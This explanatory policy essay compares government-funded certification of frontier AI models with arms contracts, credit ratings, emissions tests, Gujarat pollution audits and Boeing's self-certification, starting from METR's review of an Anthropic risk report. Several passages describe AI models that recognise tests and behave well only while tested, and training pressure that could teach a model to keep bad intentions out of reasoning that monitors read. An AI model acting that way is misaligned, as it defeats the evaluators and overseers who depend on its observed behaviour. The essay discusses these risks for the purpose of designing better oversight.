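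Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer measure its limits, and adding similar ones would have been useless growth. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

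Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also noted that Anthropic had not followed up with people whose answers implied less risk, and that the survey's title and wording could have nudged people towards low answers.

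This looks like the kind of distortion to expect when a developer certifies its own model. It didn't require anyone to invent a result, because the company wrote the question, set the scale and decided which answers needed a second look. Anthropic received no government money for the report, so payment can't explain the problem, but paying for a favourable certificate would hardly have reduced it.

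METR's response counts against the simplest theory of capture, in which evaluators say whatever developers want to hear. METR depends on developers for access and free tokens, but it still said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks, though. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. An evaluator probably loses less goodwill by criticising the argument while accepting the conclusion than by calling a model dangerous. And since METR takes no money from AI companies, we can't infer from its candour how an evaluator with a $20 million contract would behave.

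Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication and a right to remove sensitive information. It used neither, but the public would not normally see a review that a developer had blocked. Anthropic had let METR say throughout that the review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants to drop the general veto in future. Later in 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies had no right to approve the report, though METR said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

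Comparing drafts of an evaluation doesn't show why the criticism changed. A draft of METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. A reader could suspect that METR softened its criticism, as the Army's verdict on the Sergeant York softened while moving up the chain of command. But METR says that Anthropic's publication review didn't change any of its conclusions, and that Anthropic had addressed many of the issues by revising its report.

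A 2025 correction supports that explanation. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

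All of this depended on Anthropic being willing to take part. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

### Time and access

Even an honest and diligent evaluator can miss flaws if the developer gives it too little time or information. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model and demand very short turnarounds. Their evidence is second-hand, and some of them work for organisations that might benefit from better-funded independent evaluation. But METR describes similar limits in its reviews, even with a developer that cooperated.

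In 2025 METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers, to check whether those answers were accurate. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to train the models, adjusted for better training methods.

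That review took about ten weeks. The 2026 review took about seven, from March 6 to April 27, and by the end Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading developers' releases are about two months apart on average. An evaluator that takes as long as METR did may finish just as the next model arrives, and one that works faster will probably miss more.

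Poor access can produce the same results as poor effort. If tests that would have caught 80% of flaws catch only 40% because the developer withheld information, the chance of a flaw after a pass rises from 2.2% to 6.25%, as it would if the evaluator had been lazy. To tell the difference, an agency would need a record of what the evaluator asked for, what it received and when. Under a cost-plus contract, the agency would also pay the evaluator's staff while they waited for the information.

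A developer that certifies its own model already has access to it, but an agency paying for that certification would still need an outsider with similar access to check whether the developer had judged honestly.

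## Where does the comparison with the arms market fail?

Economists who study arms contracts usually assume that the supplier depends on one buyer. Lockheed Martin, for example, reported that the US government accounted for 73 percent of its sales in 2024. Most of the rest came from customers abroad, largely other governments.

Frontier AI developers earn most of their money outside the public sector. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, and $17 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that in March Anthropic's head of public-sector business told a court the company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue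 from public-sector customers in 2026. That would be about 1 percent of the year's revenue if the fourth quarter matches the third, though the comparison is rough because recurring revenue is a yearly rate rather than money received.

OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), so it has not published a comparable filing. Even if the Pentagon paid Google's award of up to $200 million in a single year, it would be less than 0.1 percent of the $350 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2024. The government probably has more leverage over SpaceX, which owns xAI and also launches satellites for NASA and the Pentagon.

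A $5 million fee for certifying a model would equal about 40 minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If the contract made the company bear 20 percent of a $1 million overrun, it would lose $200,000, too little to change how its managers run the tests. The choice between cost-plus and fixed price should therefore affect a developer much less than it affected arms makers. A developer also has little reason to pad the work with idle engineers when it could put them on products that earn far more. The government would not have to keep ordering certificates to keep the developer in business, whereas Kaldor thought it had to keep ordering tanks and aircraft to sustain arms makers.

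This difference matters most for paid self-certification, which otherwise looks most like an arms contract. A specialist evaluator is far smaller than a developer and could easily get most of its income from one agency, so the arms market's record of low bids and padded costs still applies to it.

### What the Pentagon could make Anthropic do

A dispute over military use of Claude shows how little the Pentagon could get from a developer just by being its customer. Anthropic signed its $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude to control fully autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later, according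 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government then did much more than switch suppliers. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. It also gave its own staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

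The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order let the Pentagon choose another supplier but barred it from making contractors drop unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

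Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20.

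As a customer, the Pentagon could stop buying, and Anthropic accepted that loss rather than change its terms. A company that sold three-quarters of its output to the government would have found refusing much harder. Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million in recurring revenue from defence contracts, but its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly because of how other customers might react. These were forecasts from a company seeking the court's help. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 45 percent between the second and third quarters. It might have grown faster without the dispute.

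The government also has power as a regulator. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for all its customers to ensure compliance. The department later lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". While an arms maker tried to please officials to win the next order, an AI developer may do so to avoid the next restriction, and could therefore slant a safety report even if nobody paid for it.

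The government can still be the only buyer in parts of the AI evaluation market. No private customer can order classified tests of how well a model attacks military networks, so an evaluator that hires staff with security clearances and builds a secure laboratory for this work can't sell the service to anyone else. Once it has won the first contract, a rival would need years to catch up. As in the arms market, the government would be locked in, and an evaluator could "buy in" by bidding below cost for the first contract and recovering the loss later. The government could probably pay on cost-plus terms because the service would have no commercial market. But under the June 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency leads the classified testing itself, so contractors may get only a small part of it.

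The government can also create demand by law, or by making a certificate a condition of selling to agencies. Even a voluntary scheme can create demand. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that companies could come to feel obliged to join the order's voluntary reviews, especially once their competitors have. But if developers then hire the evaluators, the government has created a market without becoming its buyer. The main danger would be that evaluators are too lenient with developers, and past arms contracts offer less evidence about that than about padded costs.

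### Other people pay for a false certificate

A cost overrun falls on the treasury and shows up in its accounts, but a danger that testing misses stays hidden and may harm people outside the contract. This can reverse the usual worry about gold-plating, because all the parties to the contract may gain from too little testing. Suppose again that a model has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw, and that better tests cost an extra $10 million per model and catch 80 percent of such flaws instead of 40 percent. The better tests would prevent another 4 flawed releases for every 100 models tested. If a flawed release does $1 billion of harm on average, they prevent $40 million of harm per model, well above their extra cost. But if the agency bears only a tenth of the harm, it saves only $4 million. An agency that considered only its own budget would buy the weaker tests unless it bore at least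 a quarter of the harm.

If officials judged evaluators by accidents, they would also learn very slowly which ones were good. Imagine an agency that certifies 20 models a year, and suppose that one in 20 of the flawed ones causes a visible accident. With the weaker tests, 6.25 percent of certified models are flawed, so the agency would see an accident about once every 16 years. With the better tests, it would see one about every 45 years. Most officials would retire before they had seen enough accidents to tell the difference. Low bids and weak tests could therefore persist much longer than low cost estimates, which the Pentagon could usually compare with the bills within a few years.

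A contract can't easily make the people who caused this loss pay for it. According to Dina, Anthropic warned in its filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Lockheed survived its $200 million loss on the C-5A, but an evaluator with a few dozen staff could not pay for even a small part of a disaster.

The contrast with weapons is only partial. The soldiers who rode in a Bradley had no say in its contract either, and the Army's early tests did not show how much danger they were in. The history of weapons testing is therefore a better guide to this problem than the history of weapons costs. The government might also have to pay for much of an uninsurable disaster, but it would pay long after officials had chosen the tests, and the expense would not appear in their current budget.

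### A certificate works only if people believe it

Unlike a transport aircraft, which can carry tanks whatever anyone thinks of it, a certificate has no effect until somebody believes it and acts differently. It is information, like a credit rating, and if it is wrong, its users can lose far more than the buyer paid for it.

Suppose a hospital would gain $1 million from using a sound model and lose $12 million from using a flawed one. If the chance of a flaw is 10 percent, the hospital would lose $300,000 on average by using the model, so it should decline. An honest certificate that lowers the chance to 6.25 percent turns this into an average gain of about $190,000. But if the hospital trusts a certificate based on worthless tests, it uses the model and loses $300,000 on average. If a thousand hospitals trust the same certificate, they lose an average of $300 million in total.

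Gold-plating can do more damage in certification than in weapons. A needless feature on a fighter wastes money but usually makes the aircraft slightly better. Fifty near-duplicate tests in a certification report can make readers more confident in a model without making it any safer, and a hospital that trusts the report may stop running its own checks.

An evaluator also has a reason to be careful because it depends on people believing its certificates. If people catch it selling one worthless certificate, they may stop trusting all the others. An arms maker with a bad missile can still sell its aircraft, because the buyer can test those separately. This risk to its reputation should make an evaluator less willing to bid low and skimp on the tests, but only if it expects people to find out. With one visible accident every 16 years, it might reasonably take the risk.

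The Pentagon's label on Anthropic is an unusual example of how much an official statement about safety can affect a company's business. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the label applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. But more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts, and one financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract, according to court filings that The Standard summarises. Negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions also ran into trouble.

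If Anthropic's account is accurate, a government can influence more sales by making a statement about a supplier than by paying the supplier for tests. The statement may also reflect something other than the evidence. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, while the appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view under the other law. A favourable certificate could also depart from the evidence if an agency wanted to reward a developer.

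Some weapons depend on belief too. A nuclear missile deters an enemy only if the enemy thinks it will work, so the government that owns it has a reason to keep quiet about any doubts. Officials hope never to use the missile, so they must rely on tests. AI certification is more like these missiles than like an anti-aircraft gun that breaks down in front of its crew.

### The company under test controls access

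The Air Force could make missile builders answer the Aerospace Corporation's questions because it paid the builders and could write that duty into their contracts. An agency that hires an AI evaluator may have no contract with the developer, or only a minor one. The evaluator still needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, so it has a reason to please the developer even though the developer doesn't pay it.

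Suppose an evaluator expects $20 million in profit from a government contract to test four developers' models. If it reports a serious flaw in one model, that model's developer might refuse to work with it again. An agency that needs all four models tested may then have to replace the evaluator with one the developer will accept. If the chance of losing the contract this way is 30 percent, reporting the flaw has an expected cost of $6 million. If a concealed flaw has a 20 percent chance of being exposed later, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $30 million to outweigh that loss. With a smaller penalty, the evaluator would have a financial reason to write a lenient report even if the agency wanted an accurate one.

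Public money removes less of the pressure on an evaluator than the arms comparison suggests. In the Sergeant York programme, the Army wanted the gun and also controlled most of the testing. In AI evaluation, even if a neutral government paid for all the work, the developer could still decide which evaluators got access to its models.

Access remains largely voluntary, even at companies that welcome it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to host embedded evaluators unilaterally, but to take the other steps in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the entire industry does. A developer can also have honest reasons to refuse access. Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the confidentiality and intellectual property terms before they let the government see a model early, because those terms are still negotiable.

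The government could demand access for testers as a condition of buying the model. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than accept unlimited lawful use, but letting in testers is a much smaller concession, and many developers would probably agree to it. A law requiring access would be stronger, since it would also cover developers that sell nothing to the government. The June export restrictions suggest that officials can put heavy pressure on a developer without buying anything. But if officials can use that pressure freely, evaluators and developers may worry more about pleasing them than about finding flaws.

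### The model can change, or recognise the test

A bomber can stay in service for decades, and a good test of its wing stays useful for much of that time. But a developer may alter or replace an AI model within weeks. The winner of a contract therefore can't count on making the same product for 15 years, which weakens one cause of buying in. An agency could in principle choose a new evaluator for each release, but the old one already has the staff, the secret tests and the developer's trust, and can start on the first day.

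Excessive testing also does more harm when models change rapidly. If a model stays current for two months, an extra month of tests uses up half the period in which its certificate is most useful. An evaluator that pads its hours would then delay the certificate as well as overcharge the agency.

Bajari and Tadelis argued that cost-plus suits work that is likely to change, because the two sides don't have to renegotiate the price each time. Their reasoning seems to favour cost-plus for testing a model that its developer keeps updating. But in a radar contract, the buyer who asks for a change also pays for it. In AI certification, the developer can change the model mid-test, and the agency pays the evaluator to start again. Officials could easily mistake the resulting overrun for waste by the evaluator.

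Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. A missile on a test range can't do this, although its makers can prepare it with unusual care. Suppose an evaluator's tests catch 80 percent of the flawed models that don't recognise the tests, but half of all flawed models do recognise them and behave well throughout. The tests then catch only 40 percent of flawed models. Even an honest, hard-working and well-paid evaluator may therefore give the agency a clean report on a dangerous model.

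No share ratio or penalty can correct for a model that recognises its tests. More money could make matters worse if the evaluator spends it on more tests of the same kind. A model that recognises the first hundred will probably recognise the next hundred, so the added tests would make the evaluation look thorough but find almost nothing. Developing tests that a model can't recognise would be more useful, but nobody can predict what that would cost, which is the traditional argument for cost-plus contracts.

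The Bradley tests became more useful once the vehicles carried live fuel and ammunition, which suggests a partial answer. An AI evaluator can copy the conditions of ordinary use as closely as possible and watch how a model behaves after release. This will be difficult for rare and dangerous tasks, because ordinary users seldom attempt them.

### Developers have their own reasons to test

A missile maker usually had little reason to test its product beyond what the contract required, because the Pentagon was its only large customer. AI developers have many customers who can leave if a model invents facts, leaks private data or deletes their files. Developers would therefore run many tests even if no government paid for them. This weakens the prediction that a developer will test as little as the contract allows. It also means the government could waste money on tests the developer would have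 run anyway, a problem arms buyers seldom had to worry about.

The stock market may give developers another reason to be candid. A company that sells shares in the United States has to tell investors about the main risks to its business, and can face lawsuits if it misleads them. Anthropic's filing included the risk of AI systems acting on their own, according to Deccan Chronicle. But Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business. Investors also care mainly about how much a danger could harm the company, which may be far less than it could harm everyone else.

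Customers penalize developers only for flaws that hurt the customers themselves. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets it has no reason to complain, so the developer loses no sale. A government that pays for tests should expect to learn most from those that look for harm to people other than the customer.

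## Do other markets for paid certificates give a better guide?

Unlike in arms contracts, the company being audited would pay for most of the planned audits of frontier AI. Bond issuers, car owners and factories have paid for their own certificates for decades, and economists have measured how this affected the results. Aircraft makers certify some of their own work for the US government, so they are the closest civilian equivalent of an AI developer that certifies its own model.

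### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a published opinion, usually a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. One common explanation for the change is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying.

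*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

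The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category and cut the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as we would expect if the fees caused the change.

But higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same two switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, compared with agencies paid by investors. Its explanation is that companies share more private information with an agency they have a contract with. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 because it knew less. Both studies could be right, since an agency could learn more about all its clients and still favour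 the most valuable ones.

AI developers also control private information, and an evaluator they hire may see much more of it than an outsider would. If the hired evaluator finds 80 percent of serious flaws and reports three-quarters of those it finds, it reports 60 percent of them overall. An honest outsider with poor access might find and report only 40 percent. Developer-paid evaluation could therefore be more informative despite its bias, provided that readers know about the bias and allow for it.

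Rating agencies have long argued that their reputation keeps them honest, because investors would ignore an agency they didn't trust and no single fee is worth that risk. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this defence but cites studies, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, that found that who paid affected ratings anyway. The defence is fairly plausible for ordinary corporate bonds, because an agency has many such clients, investors can count the defaults, and a distortion of a fifth of a rating category is modest.

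Reputation did much less to protect investors in mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, if one rating agency wouldn't give a package of mortgages the top rating, a bank would go to another. A few large banks brought the agencies deal after deal, and the products were too new to have much of a record. Investors learned how poor the ratings were only when the housing market collapsed.

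Changing who pays might not be enough to make ratings accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping for high ones, but argues that critics are wrong to expect that removing that incentive alone will make ratings accurate. An agency paid by investors can also have clients who dislike bad news, such as a fund that already owns the bond.

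### Car emissions tests

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied a period when the price was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't attract drivers with a cheaper test, but they could attract them by passing cars that should have failed. When a garage failed a car, the owner was 11 percent less likely to return the following year. The garage then risked losing repair work worth far more than the test, since servicing and repairing a common car can cost over $2,000 a year.

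Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Cars failed 7 percent of the time. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, which means that about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

Nobody retested the cars, so the evidence of cheating is indirect, but other explanations don't fit it well. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not pass more of them when other garages were nearby. Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, because mechanics could more easily get these through the test by erasing their stored fault codes. Garages in their first year responded to nearby rivals about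 four times as strongly as established ones did.

The New York figures may greatly understate what happens when competition first arrives. In Chile, the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older cars to measure what happened when the government let in another firm. The emissions pass rate at existing firms rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, roughly halving the share of cars they rejected. The rise was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival. It began about six months before the new firm opened, which suggests that the existing firms were already building a reputation for easy passes.

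Air pollution in these markets rose by about 20 percent. That estimate is less certain than the change in pass rates, partly because a California study that Barahona and colleagues cite found that repairing cars that had failed their tests made no measurable difference to air quality. They also explain that the New York effect was so small because many garages are already lenient once several compete, so adding one more changes little. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect.

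These results reverse the usual lesson from arms buying, that more bidders are better. When a company chooses who tests it, each additional tester gives it another chance to find a lenient one. Barahona and colleagues therefore favour giving each market to a single testing firm. A state that licensed a dozen AI evaluators and let developers pick among them would create something like the New York market, even if it fixed the price of an audit.

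A garage that tests a car hoping to repair it later is also in much the same position as a consultancy that audits a developer while doing other business with it, as Accenture does with Anthropic. The pressure on an AI evaluator could be stronger, because losing one driver does a garage little harm, while an evaluator may have only a few possible clients. On the other hand, people are much more likely to notice a well-known auditor approving a dangerous model than one mechanic erasing a fault code, if the model's faults ever come to light.

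### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make paid inspectors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator. On paper, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and an audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

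Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably did not take all the samples.

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and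 the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old rules, where the auditors didn't expect the checks. The auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'.

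The table covers all the pollutants. Its last row, calculated from the first two, assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit was really over it | 34% | 8% |

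Under the old rules, the regulator could learn little from a clean report, because 44 percent of readings were over the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator usually saved its worst penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit, so more honest audits reduced pollution mainly where factories had reason to fear the regulator's response.

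Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all four. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year later. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at that point, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the bonus wasn't assigned at random and something else could have changed at the same time.

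The changes probably also depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have been valuable to an auditor despite occasional checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still have had a reason to skip samples. A government that copied only the cheapest change could therefore get much less than a quarter of the benefit.

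The old system resembles developer-paid evaluation where the law requires audits, as it will in Illinois from 2028. The new one is closer to government-paid evaluation, even if the companies ultimately provided the money, because they would no longer choose the auditor or control its fee.

But the engineering colleges had an easier job than anyone checking an AI evaluator would, because they could repeat a measurement at the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. If two teams test an AI model and disagree, one may have used better methods. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could encourage both to run the same standard tests and miss the same flaws. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder with six developers and only a few evaluators able to test their models.

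### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, delegates part of this work to some Boeing employees. These authorised representatives check that designs and finished aircraft meet FAA rules, but Boeing pays their salaries and controls their careers.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on just one of the two sensors measuring the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and another from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

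After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found that a Boeing representative raised concerns within the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA.

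Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software switched on unexpectedly in a simulator, and that the pilot had called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and no rule required it to, so the company could comply with the certification rules while withholding some of the most important evidence.

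The regulator's own staff did not always provide an independent check either. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request. Handing certification back to government employees would not have helped in those cases. The US Army similarly had its own reasons to defend the Bradley.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve. Other people also made mistakes. The crew on the flight before the first crash, for example, had regained control of the same aircraft but had not recorded how. Air travel had also become much safer over the preceding two decades, while manufacturers were certifying some of their own work. The MAX crashes show how badly self-certification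 can fail, but not how often it does, or how many of the same faults government inspectors would have missed.

After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could act as a representative and ordered an expert review. The reviewers reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere with representatives, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through their pay.

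In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited how many of the jets Boeing could build. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing alternated weeks doing the final checks on new aircraft. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that their findings were similar. In July 2026 the FAA decided that Boeing could again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

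Taking turns was a sensible way to compare a company's inspectors with the government's, but Boeing knew the FAA was making the comparison, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful. The final checks also establish only whether each aircraft is safe and matches the approved design. They would not have caught the MCAS problem, which was part of the design. An AI developer could likewise confirm that every copy of its model was the approved version without finding a flaw in the model itself.

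An AI developer that certifies its own model would have much the same conflict of interest as Boeing, but aviation has protections that AI lacks. The FAA has detailed design rules and can ground an aircraft, and investigators can usually work out from flight recorders and wreckage why it crashed. Regulators still grounded the MAX only after two crashes, even though Boeing stood to lose billions of dollars if customers stopped trusting the aircraft.

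### Which market is closest?

The table compares the usual arrangement in each market. For AI, it describes the audits that developers have promised to buy.

| Market | Who chooses the supplier or certifier | Who pays | Who is harmed by errors | How soon errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms contracts | Government | Government | Taxpayers and troops | Overruns within years; some faults only in battle |
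| Credit ratings | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Investors | Often years later, after defaults |
| Car emissions tests | Driver | Driver | People who breathe the air | Rarely, unless someone retests the car |
| Gujarat audits, old rules | Factory | Factory | People living nearby | Rarely, unless someone repeats the measurement |
| Aircraft self-certification | Manufacturer, under FAA supervision | Manufacturer | Passengers and crew | After a crash: 17 months into service for the MAX |
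| Frontier AI audits | Developer | Developer | Users and outsiders | Possibly years later, or never |

Credit ratings, especially those of mortgage securities, are the best match for audits that developers buy. In both markets, the product is complicated and new, whoever judges it needs confidential information, and a few large clients provide much of the work. An auditor that earned all its income in equal fees from three developers would lose a third of it if one left. The main difference is that bonds default often enough for investors to track each agency's mistakes. AI accidents may be too rare, or too hard to trace, for anyone to do the same with evaluators.

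The Gujarat experiment is less similar but gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, because researchers assigned the new rules at random. It also supports the view that honesty depends less on the type of contract than on who controls the evaluator's next job. Auditors worked for a fixed fee under both the old and the new rules, yet their honesty changed greatly. Garages in New York also charged a fixed fee and still became more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Cost-plus contracts would have paid for more careful measurements in both places, but the customer would still have wanted a pass.

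We shouldn't use any of these markets to predict the size of the bias in AI certificates. A bias of a fifth of a rating category can't be converted into a number of missed flaws, and although a third of Gujarat's clean readings were false, the share of false AI certificates could be different. The direction of the bias is easier to predict. Evaluators will probably be most lenient with the clients whose business they need most, particularly if nobody repeats their tests.

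For developers that certify their own models, Boeing is a better guide than the arms makers. Like a government relying on an AI certificate, the FAA had to protect people who had no part in the arrangement, and it depended on the company's employees to tell it about dangers. We can learn little from Boeing about what happens if the government also pays for the certificate, so the record of arms makers certifying their own costs is still useful for that question.

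The arms market remains the closest match when a government itself chooses and pays an outside evaluator. The other markets offer little guidance on padded hours or dependence on an evaluator's secret tests. But unlike most arms buyers, the government could copy Gujarat's repeat measurements fairly cheaply, by paying a second team to redo a random sample of the first team's tests.

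## How could a government contract for AI evaluation be written to limit the distortions?

Gujarat's auditors became far more honest once factories stopped choosing and paying them and someone else repeated some of their measurements. Several proposals for AI evaluation use similar safeguards. No government has tried them on AI evaluators yet, so the case for each depends on evidence from other fields and on how well the obvious objections can be answered.

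### Taking the choice away from whoever pays

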